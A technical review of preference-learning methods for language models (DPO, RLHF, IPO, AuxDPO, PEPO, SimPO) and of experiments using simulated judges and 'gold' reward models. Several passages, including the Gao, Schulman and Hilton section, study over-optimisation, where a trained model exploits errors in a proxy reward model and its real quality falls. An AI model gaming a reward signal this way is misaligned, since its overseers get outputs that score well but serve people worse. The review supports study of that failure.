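The loss compares the judge's probabilities with those given by a model's implicit scores. V orders the responses correctly, but its probabilities are far too extreme. Its scores imply that b beats c 97 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent. U's scores imply 15 per cent, which puts b and c in the wrong order, yet the average loss on such a pair is 1.22 for U and 1.44 for V. The win rate depends only on how often each model produces each response, and U produces the worst response a third of the time. Part of the gap in loss comes from contests in which both models produce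 the same response, where the loss is always 0.693. Without these contests the losses are 0.557 and 0.617, so the order does not change.

The mismatch between loss and win rate can be much larger. Zhang and Ranganath also compare a model with probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and one with (0.8, 0.001, 0.199). The figures in their appendix for this pair do not follow from the stated probabilities. Recalculated, the first model has a loss of 0.686 and a win rate of 0.509, and the second has a loss of 0.860 and a win rate of 0.779. Anyone choosing by loss would therefore keep the first model, even though it has barely improved and the second wins far more often.

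Sampling responses from the model under test does not solve the problem, and it introduces another, because changing the model changes which pairs enter the average. A model with probabilities (0.65, 0.22, 0.13) has a loss of 0.446, lower than the RLHF target's 0.476. Online versions of DPO avoid optimising for this spurious improvement by treating the sampling distribution as fixed when they compute each training step.

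Ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the RLHF target has the lowest possible loss, 0.613. But U and V then have losses of 0.841 and 0.932, both worse than the reference model's 0.693, although each beats the reference model about 70 per cent of the time. Their losses are high because 40 per cent of the pairs compare b with c, which neither model ranks correctly.

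A fixed dataset also contains no information about responses outside it. Zhang and Ranganath give the example of a reference model that produces only two good responses. A trained model could rank those two correctly, and so have a low loss, while mostly producing a third response that the judge dislikes. RLHF would penalise this heavily because its KL term is an average over the trained model's own responses, whereas the DPO loss includes only responses in the dataset. Win rate is therefore a better basis than validation loss for choosing between saved versions of a model. The mismatch between loss and win rate may also explain why stopping DPO after a single pass over the data often helps.

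### When the language model cannot express the true scores

These comparisons involved models that had not reached the optimum, but *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and perfect optimisation. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its implicit scores cannot take every combination of values. If the model cannot produce the true scores, DPO finds the scores whose implied probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data.

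This weighting causes the problem. In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model produces them equally often. The language model has a single parameter θ and produces them with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its implicit scores, measured relative to response 3, are βθ, −βθ and 0, whereas the true ones are 1, 2 and 0. Raising the score of response 1 always lowers that of response 2, so no value of θ can match the true scores.

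Suppose nearly all the labels compare responses 1 and 3. The judge prefers response 1 with probability σ(1), or 0.731, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. Under the resulting implicit scores, response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.881, but the true probability is 0.269. At β = 10, the trained model produces responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. Response 2, the best of the three, is now the least likely, and the average score has fallen from 2 to 1.97.

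RLHF with accurate scores would do better using the same one-parameter model, setting θ to about −0.05 and raising the average score to 2.02. It cannot lower the average score below the reference model's, because leaving the model unchanged is always possible and incurs no penalty.

If nearly all the labels compared responses 1 and 2 instead, DPO would also give θ = −0.05. With equal numbers of each pair it would give about −0.043, which is nearly right. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction only when more than about 65 per cent of the labels compare responses 1 and 3, assuming the other two pairs split the rest equally. The failure therefore requires a lopsided dataset, but developers rarely control which pairs of responses resemble each other in the ways that affect a network. More labels in the same proportions would not help, and neither would a reference model with wider coverage, since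 this one already produces each response a third of the time.

The remedy, AuxDPO, adds a correction to each response's implicit score during training. Unrestricted corrections could fit the labels without any change to the language model, so Gopalan and colleagues allow only corrections that, to a first approximation, would not change the RLHF solution. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore receive the same correction. Adding 1.5 to each changes the implicit scores from −0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0. These scores fit every pair perfectly, so the proportions in the data no longer matter, and βθ = −0.5 is the RLHF solution. AuxDPO uses two extra numbers for each labelled pair and enforces the restriction through a penalty in the loss. The proof that it recovers the RLHF solution applies when β is large enough to keep the trained model close to the reference model.

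They tested AuxDPO on three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and then measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro instead, accuracy was 46.6 per cent after DPO and 52.0 per cent after AuxDPO. In every comparison, models trained with AuxDPO also gave the correct or preferred response the higher probability more often than models trained with DPO did.

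These gains are large, but they do not show that misspecification caused DPO's lower accuracy. The true scores behind UltraFeedback are unknown, and the extra numbers might help for another reason, such as compensating for mistaken labels. A stronger test would use a known Bradley–Terry judge and vary how often each pair appears, as the three-response example does.

### When one response always wins

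Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that as preferences approach certainty, the score gap grows without bound and overrides the KL penalty. This problem is more serious for DPO because it has no separate reward model whose imperfect fit might keep the scores finite, a point that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats. If every label for a pair favours y over y′, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit scores grows, and perfect training would drive the probability of y′ to zero at any β.

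Labels are often unanimous even when the judge is uncertain. If a beats b with probability 0.9, ten independent judgements all agree 35 per cent of the time. Pairs usually get only one label, and those pairs are always unanimous.

The objection is stronger the more a network treats each pair separately. When a network shares what it learns across similar pairs, a label in one direction can offset a label in the other, and the gap can settle at a finite value. When a network can memorise its dataset, only early stopping limits the gap.

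Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call their method for training towards the plain win-rate target identity preference optimisation (IPO), because it leaves preference probabilities unchanged. Like DPO, it learns directly from a fixed dataset. Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats a response from the anchor, and let

D(y,y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The solution to the KL-penalised win-rate objective satisfies D(y,y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β for every pair. One could train a model by minimising the squared error in these equations, but nobody observes w. They prove that single labels can take its place if both responses in each pair are independent draws from the anchor. The loss for a labelled pair is then

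(D(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β))².

Every label pulls D towards the same finite value, so a unanimous pair no longer creates an infinite gap.

The three-response environment shows how the labels can replace w. At β = 1, the labels for a and b set a target for D(a,b) of 0.5 nine times in ten and −0.5 once in ten, so the average target is 0.4. The average target is 0.1 for D(b,c) and 0.431 for D(a,c). No model can match all three, because D(a,c) must equal D(a,b) + D(b,c), which would be 0.5. With pairs drawn from the reference model, the values that minimise squared error are 0.372 for D(a,b), 0.093 for D(b,c) and 0.466 for D(a,c). As the theorem requires, these are the differences between the average win probabilities, which are 0.872 for a, 0.500 for b and 0.407 for c.

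If one of two responses always wins and the reference model produces them equally often, DPO raises the winner's probability to 1 at any penalty strength β. IPO raises it to σ(1/(2β)), which is 62 per cent at β = 1 and 51 per cent at β = 10. The researchers also trained small models on three responses, with one label for each pair and all labels consistent with a single ranking. In ten runs at each setting, DPO converged to the top-ranked response however strong the penalty was, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. They did not test IPO on language models.

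Later work has criticised both IPO's uniform target and the kind of control it provides. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, so it exaggerates the difference between two nearly equal responses and understates a large one. This is less of a problem when each pair has many labels, because contradictory labels reduce the average target gap for close pairs. With one label per pair, the model can distinguish a close pair from a clear one only by generalising from similar pairs.

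*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. Suppose there are three possible responses, a, b and c, where c is the worst and the dataset compares only a and b. A model that gives them probabilities (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) has the same ratio of a to b as a reference model with (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), so the two have the same IPO loss. But the first model's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.67, and it nearly always produces c. DPO has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in IPO, and their proof of a unique solution requires the dataset to cover every response that the reference model can produce.

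Because the plain win-rate target depends on the anchor, IPO's solution also depends on how developers sample the pairs, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. Under a Bradley–Terry judge, DPO's solution does not depend on the sampling if the model can express the true scores and the pairs connect all the responses. IPO gives up this advantage in return for protection against overconfident labels.

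In experiments by Gopalan and colleagues, neither IPO nor DPO was consistently better. After training on UltraFeedback, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 31.7 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with IPO, compared with 27.1 per cent with DPO. But their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved less with IPO than with DPO when the training and test pairs came from the same benchmark.

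### Whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the RLHF solution gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The KL penalty can prevent this if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. They conclude that DPO's derivation is invalid in such cases.

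The three-response environment violates their condition at β = 2, where the RLHF target still produces b more often than a. DPO has the same target, in which the odds of a over b are three times the reference model's. The difference between the implicit scores of a and b is therefore 2 · log 3, or 2.20, and the implied probability that a beats b is σ(2.20) = 0.9, which matches the judge's exactly. The derivation of DPO requires only that the ratios of the solution's probabilities to the reference model's give the right score gaps, even if the solution doesn't produce a more often than b.

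Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under a Bradley–Terry judge, regardless of how the reference model ranks responses. They also proved that, for any judge, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model, provided that a best fit with finite scores exists. Both results assume that the language model can express the solution. The condition that Yang and colleagues impose is therefore unnecessary for the optima to coincide.

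Their analysis does identify a practical risk that a developer might see the loss fall and wrongly assume that the model now usually produces the better response. DPO rewards a model for favouring the preferred response more than the reference model does, even if the model still favours the other response. The training signal also weakens as the model improves. In the example, the weight on a label that ranks a above b falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.04 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Switching to RLHF at β = 2 would produce the same model, but lowering β below about 1.37 would help because the target shared by both methods then favours a.

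Yang and colleagues propose an alternative, constrained preference optimisation, which adds constraints that push the preferred response above the rejected one. They report better results than existing methods on standard benchmarks. Their method changes the target rather than repairing DPO's algebra, which makes sense for someone who trusts the labels more than the reference model.

### Over-optimisation and the missing penalty on new responses

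DPO can also make a language model worse while its training loss continues to improve, which researchers call over-optimisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which this appeared before the end of the first pass over the data. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the implicit scores match what people want less closely as the trained model moves further from the reference model.

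Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, attribute over-optimisation to a lack of caution about uncertain scores. If two responses have nearly equal estimated scores, DPO and RLHF both favour the one with the higher estimate, even when that estimate is much less certain, which makes the other response the safer choice. With many possible responses, some poor ones will have high estimates by chance. The theoretical guarantees for DPO therefore require data that cover the responses of every candidate language model, whereas a cautious method needs data that cover only the responses of a good one.

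Earlier cautious versions of DPO required either the distribution that generated the responses or a model that covers the same responses. Developers often have neither. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. The new method, PEPO, instead splits the dataset into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style model on each, using small add-on sets of weights to save memory. It puts the models' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to sum to one. A response therefore gets a low probability if only one model gives it a high one.

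Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs good coverage of only one strong language model when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and there are finitely many prompts and responses. Their proof assumes that the language model can assign any probabilities to responses, so it does not address the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe. In experiments, PEPO improved on DPO for three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. It takes more computation to run because it generates candidate responses and rejects some, and it is slowest on prompts where the separate models disagree.

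Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model and uses a response's average log-probability per token as its implicit score. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of this method by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. The score becomes α log π(y|x), where α is the weight on entropy, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels as it does in DPO. SimPO's division by length and the fixed margin it adds between the two scores are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

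With finitely many responses, rewarding entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a model that produces every response equally often. For the three-response judge with α = 1, the target would be (0.84, 0.09, 0.06), regardless of the original model. This is harmless when all three responses are sensible, but it would pull a model that can produce any string of text towards nonsense, because nearly all possible strings are nonsense.

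SimPO works well on fixed datasets, so Çağatan and Akgün tested whether its objective also works when the language model generates new responses during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries. Every version with the entropy reward over-optimised at the learning rate where the KL-penalised version remained stable. Lower learning rates stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the entropy reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point with the entropy objective, even at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower than the one that worked with the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the odd result for the middle-sized model could be due to chance. They suggest that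 a fixed dataset and SimPO's margin may provide some of the restraint that otherwise comes from a reference model.

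## Training a small language model against a judge that stands in for people

The calculations for the three-response environment assumed that training reaches the optimum. Training a real language model may not, and Zhang and Ranganath tested how much this matters. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and two datasets of human choices. In OpenAssistant, volunteers ranked several replies to the same prompt, and Zhang and Ranganath split each ranking into every possible pair of replies. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, crowdworkers chose the better of two replies to a conversation.

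For each dataset, they first trained an oracle judge and replaced the human labels with the judge's. They then trained the language models on the judge's labels and used the same judge to compute the trained models' win rates.

### How the judge works

The judge is a Pythia-2.8B model. It takes the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Models of this kind often favour whichever response comes first, so Zhang and Ranganath run the judge on both orders and average the results. They also sharpen its probabilities with a temperature of 0.2, which multiplies the log-odds by five. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.88, and one of 0.7 becomes 0.986.

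The judge does not have to follow the Bradley–Terry model, because it computes a separate number for each pair instead of a score for each response. Its preferences could therefore form a cycle. Sharpening does not cause violations of the model, because multiplying every log-odds by five is the same as multiplying the Bradley–Terry scores by five.

Relabelling gives the experiment a known ground truth. The same function produces the labels and the grades, so a low win rate can't result from a difference in taste between annotators and evaluators. More usefully, researchers can train with the function itself instead of a learned classifier, which removes all estimation error and would be impossible with people.

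Treating the judge as the ground truth makes its mistakes correct by definition. The judge agrees with the human annotator on 68.8 per cent of comparisons. If a trained model wins 80 per cent of comparisons under this judge, and the judge's disagreements with people don't depend on which model wrote the response, people would prefer the trained model only 0.8 × 0.688 + 0.2 × 0.312, or 61 per cent, of the time. The true figure could be lower, because training favours whatever the judge overrates.

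### Two ways to learn the judge's preferences

Zhang and Ranganath trained two kinds of classifier on the oracle's labels: a Bradley–Terry reward model and a free pairwise judge that takes both responses together, as the oracle does.

| Learner | Accuracy on OpenAssistant | Accuracy on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 82.8% | 81.36% |
| Free pairwise judge | 80.47% | 85.16% |

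Both learners match the oracle far more often than the oracle matches people, which is possible because of sharpening. If the oracle had chosen one response in every pair with probability 0.7, even a perfect learner would have matched its labels only 70 per cent of the time.

How people produced the two datasets may not explain the split result, because the labels now come from the oracle. A single score should suit the OpenAssistant volunteers' rankings, which cannot contain cycles, while Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness might need a more flexible judge. But the oracle judged each pair separately, so its choices among several replies to one prompt could form cycles.

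The explanation fails on Anthropic's data for a different reason. Most conversations there have only one pair of replies, and a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce any label on a pair whose responses appear nowhere else by giving the chosen response the higher score. Cycles therefore cannot account for the free judge's lead of nearly four points. Accuracy also depends only on which response a model rates as more likely to win, so getting the odds wrong does not lower it as long as every pair is in the right order. The lead more likely arises because a network can detect the difference between two responses more easily when it processes them side by side. The free judge also has the same form as the oracle it imitates.

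Chance could also account for much of the pattern. Three of the four accuracies equal whole numbers of correct answers out of 128 (106, 103 and 109), so the test may have used 128 pairs, although the fourth accuracy does not fit. With 128 pairs, the Bradley–Terry model's lead on OpenAssistant would be three answers, or about 2.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be nearly five percentage points if the two learners' errors were independent, and somewhat less if they tended to occur on the same pairs.

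Another comparison favours the free judge, but mainly on reasoning tasks. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained both kinds of classifier from the same language model on the same preference data. They then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, accuracy on reasoning tasks was 87.8 per cent for the Bradley–Terry version and 94.8 per cent for the pairwise one. In the other three categories, the two were within two points of each other. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same pattern, with 74.2 and 80.7 per cent on reasoning. Ye and colleagues had tuned the data mixture and settings mainly for the Bradley–Terry model, so the comparison if anything favours that model.

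These results are good evidence that pairwise judges can be easier to train, but not that people's preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Each RewardBench item is again a single pair, and some set of scores can always order a single pair correctly. Ye and colleagues also take the accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models on human labels, only about 70 per cent, as a sign that the model fits people poorly. That figure is just as consistent with people who follow the model exactly but often choose between responses of similar quality.

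### What predicted the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath compared supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses and DPO with RLHF and other methods that maximise some form of win rate under a KL penalty. The methods that optimise win rate have a theoretical advantage, but in practice they did worse than the theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath attribute this to the difficulty of optimising them.

The experiments varied three parts of the objective: the function h that transforms the probability of winning, the penalty weight β, and the preference classifier used in training. The training loss a run reached predicted its win rate better than any of these three did.

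The most informative runs used the oracle itself as the classifier, which removed the errors a learned classifier makes. If those errors had been the main obstacle, the win rate should have risen consistently, but it did not. The main obstacle is more likely reinforcement learning itself, which has to estimate how to change billions of parameters from a limited sample of the model's own responses. Developers therefore gain little from a better training target if their training runs stop far short of it.

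Given this result, anyone training a model of this size would probably gain more from better optimisation than from a more refined objective. The result is weaker evidence about whether the Bradley–Terry assumption does any harm, because the two learned classifiers differed by only two to four points in accuracy, so exchanging one for the other was a small change. A judge with many cycles in its preferences would be a harder test of the assumption.

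The measurements are also imprecise, because Zhang and Ranganath tested on 100 prompts. If each prompt contributed one response with a clear winner, a win rate near one half would have a standard error of five percentage points, so two models would have to differ by considerably more than that to be ranked reliably. Results at one model size also may not hold at others. Çağatan and Akgün's 2.8-billion-parameter model, for example, behaved differently from smaller and larger models in the same family. Larger models with better-tuned training might come closer to their targets, and the choice of target would then matter more.

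### A larger judge and a larger learner

Ye and colleagues ran a simulation with the same design but bigger models. Their ground truth is a pairwise preference model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It takes the prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and its preference for response A is the probability it assigns to the letter A as the next word. They randomly switched the order of the responses during its training to reduce position bias.

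Ye and colleagues trained Zephyr-SFT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. For DPO and IPO, they sampled two responses to each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had the judge label them. They also tested an online version of IPO with three rounds of training. In each round, the current model produced four responses per prompt, the judge picked the best through a small tournament, and the researchers added the new labels to the old ones.

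| Model | Win rate against offline IPO, under the judge | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.1% | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.36% |
| Online IPO | 78% | 17.67% |

The last column comes from AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark that uses a version of GPT-4 as both the opponent and the judge. It is a partial check on the simulated truth. The two judges' results agree on the large differences but differ on how DPO compares with IPO. IPO clearly beats DPO under the Llama judge, and with 3,000 test prompts the gap is too large to be chance. The two methods are level on AlpacaEval 2, so an experimenter who used only the Llama judge would have reported an advantage for IPO that the second judge doesn't show.

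The online version's success doesn't show that abandoning the Bradley–Terry model helps, because the online model also received fresh labels on its own responses. A fair test would give online DPO the same number of labels. The implementation also departs from the theory by averaging the log-probabilities over the length of each response, because Ye and colleagues found that ordinary IPO performed poorly and usually did not converge.

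β had a clear effect here, unlike in the Pythia experiments. Ye and colleagues trained offline IPO with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The version at 0.1 beat the version at 0.5 in 67.3 per cent of comparisons, and the version at 0.5 beat the version at 1 in 63.2 per cent. The three versions ranked in the same order on AlpacaEval 2.

These figures also allow a rough test of the rule that odds multiply. From the first two win rates, a Bradley–Terry model of whole language models predicts that the version at 0.1 beats the version at 1 in 77.9 per cent of comparisons, and the measured figure was 76.9 per cent. So the judge's preferences nearly fit the rule here, though they didn't have to, at least when averaged over 3,000 prompts. The averages can hide violations of the rule, because cycles on different prompts may run in opposite directions and cancel.

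### Simulated annotators checked against people

Neither of these experiments included human judges at the end, but an older one did. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of human annotators, then repeated the training and grading with real ones. They prompted existing commercial models such as GPT-4 to choose between two responses, rather than training a judge, and varied the models and prompts to create 13 simulated annotators. For training labels, they also reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency.

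The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 per cent of the time, and a fourth human did so 66 per cent of the time. The datasets differ, but this comparison makes the Pythia judge's 68.8 per cent look better, because another human would also disagree with many of the single human labels that a judge disagrees with.

The random reversals also change the ground truth, turning a win probability p into 0.25 + 0.5p, so no response can win more than 75 per cent of the time. Suppose the underlying judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.9 each, which implies that it prefers a to c with probability 0.988. After the reversals, these probabilities become 0.70, 0.70 and 0.744, but Bradley–Terry would require 0.845 for the last pair. The simulated labels therefore don't follow the model even when the underlying judge does,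 although the usual winner of each pair stays the same and no cycles appear.

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by several methods, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. Every comparison was against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Method | Trained and graded in simulation | Trained and graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
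| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The simulator ranked methods well. The rank correlation between simulation and reality was 0.98 over all the systems Dubois and colleagues tested, including easy cases such as GPT-4 and the untrained LLaMA model. Among the six models that they trained both ways, or whose training did not use preferences, the correlation was 0.94, with one pair in the wrong order. DPO and RLHF tied in simulation, but nobody repeated the DPO run with people, so the experiment does not show whether the tie would have held.

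Fine-tuning on preferred responses did not improve the model in simulation and made it worse with human labels. The formula that predicts a gain from this method assumes unlimited data and perfect imitation, whereas Dubois and colleagues had 10,000 pairs.

The simulator was much worse as a source of training data for actual use. When people graded the RLHF model trained on the simulated annotators' labels, it won only 43 per cent of comparisons, slightly less than the starting model. An RLHF model trained on human labels won 55 per cent, and one trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without the added noise, won 50 per cent.

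With human labels, win rates rose at first during training and then fell, as the language model exploited errors in the reward model. The noisy simulator reproduced this over-optimisation, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. Someone using only the GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that training can safely continue for much longer than it can. The Pythia judge is closer to the single prompt in this respect, because sharpening removes most of the uncertainty from its choices, so it may understate the risk of over-optimisation with human labels.

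### Stand-in judges since 2025

Language models are now much stronger judges than those available to Dubois and colleagues, but the basic design remains in use. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) used a language model as a synthetic oracle to relabel UltraFeedback, producing 89,625 labelled pairs. They trained five pairwise preference models on separate parts of the data. On prompts that were in none of the five training sets, the models' average prediction matched the oracle 75.7 per cent of the time.

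Formenti and colleagues then trained language models to find comparisons that the five models get wrong, and used the same oracle to decide which ones counted as errors. They warn that the errors are relative to the oracle and "should not be read as departures from human judgment". The warning also applies to the Pythia win rates.

A single label from the oracle also does not show how strong its preference is. Formenti and colleagues therefore queried it 11 times about each comparison they used to count errors, with the responses in random order, and averaged the answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used ten labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of 1,000 evaluation pairs, so its ground truth was a proportion instead of a yes or no. With only ten labels, the observed proportion has a standard error of about 0.14 if the true probability is 0.7. Repeated answers from one model also measure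 that model's randomness, which may not resemble the disagreement among people.

Other experiments avoid sampling error by building the Bradley–Terry formula into the judge. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) does this for film reviews, where the better continuation is the more positive one. A sentiment classifier gives each continuation a probability of being positive, and the log-odds of that probability become its score. A continuation rated 0.9 has odds of 9 and one rated 0.8 has odds of 4, so the first wins with probability 9/13, or 0.69. Because every preference probability is known exactly, researchers can check an estimated win rate against the true value. However, the judge cannot produce cyclic preferences, and it represents only a preference for more positive reviews.

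## A large reward model as the ground truth

A reward model trained on human comparisons can score responses to any prompt, not just film reviews. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the practice of treating such a model as the ground truth. They wanted to measure how far developers can push a language model towards high scores on an imperfect reward model before the real quality of its responses falls. Human judges would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

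In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers set aside a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised language models against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and graded the results by their average gold score.

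One prompt in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, its top response was a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top response was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The experiment counts the pothole answer as better than the correct answer, "A sponge", because the gold model scores it higher.

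### Labels that ignore the size of the gap

The gold model gives each response a score, and the response with the higher score is always labeled as preferred. It is therefore not a Bradley–Terry judge, which would sometimes choose the lower-scoring response. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, but the results were noisier.

| Labelling rule | Higher score wins at a gap of 0.1 | Higher score wins at a gap of 5 |
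|---|---|---|
| Higher gold score always wins | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a quarter of labels reversed | 75% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry sampling | 52.5% | 99.3% |

Sampled labels are expected to be noisier than deterministic ones. At a reward gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,100 sampled labels for the majority to favour the better response 95 per cent of the time, while a single deterministic label always favours it.

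The drawback is that the labels record only the order of the responses. A gap of 0.1 between two gold scores produces the same label as a gap of 5, and any other set of gold scores in the same order would produce the same labels. A proxy trained on these labels tends to become overconfident, as with other unanimous labels.

Gao and colleagues corrected for this after the experiments. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial language model's outputs averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought the proxy's probabilities closest to the gold model's on validation pairs.

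Multiplying every gap by one constant can't restore everything the labels left out. Suppose a proxy gives both pairs in the table a gap of 4. The gold probabilities average 0.759, so the best multiplier is 0.287, which shrinks both gaps to 1.15. The proxy is now right on average, but it still overstates the gap for the close pair and understates it for the clear one. Real proxies should do better, because opposite labels on similar pairs keep the gaps for close pairs small.

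Recalibration does not change which response best-of-n sampling selects. Gao and colleagues thought it unlikely to matter for reinforcement learning either, because their optimiser is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Their reasoning holds only without a KL penalty, because multiplying all the scores by four has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by four.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later repeated the design with open models and added noise by reversing a quarter of the labels, as in AlpacaFarm. Over-optimisation appeared with and without the reversals, but labels reversed in this way do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

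In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) compared the two labelling methods more directly, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 pairs both deterministically and by Bradley–Terry sampling. Sampling changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, the share expected if the gold scores in every pair differed by 0.68. With sampled labels, the best achievable gold score still grew with the number of comparisons along the same kind of curve, with slightly more scatter. Deterministic labels therefore seem to be a reasonable simplification for studying such trends, but they are useless for studying how strongly a judge prefers one response.

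### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R, which starts at zero, follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly they erode. Both are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.

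For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n. Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is its location.) With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Responses drawn (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
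| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

At the peak, the β term cancels exactly half of the 2.5 points that the α term alone would give. The gold score then falls slowly because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. The score would not return to zero until about 200 billion draws.

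The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the peak is at d = 7.39, a KL divergence of 55, and the gold score there is 0.74. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

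The best-of-n formula has better support. The researchers chose it after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. The KL values are less certain, since *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound. In the three-response environment, the best of 1,000 draws is almost always a, so the true divergence is log 10, or 2.30, while the bound is 5.91. The error is large there because the same few responses keep recurring, which is much rarer with long texts.

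KL divergence is also a poor basis for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

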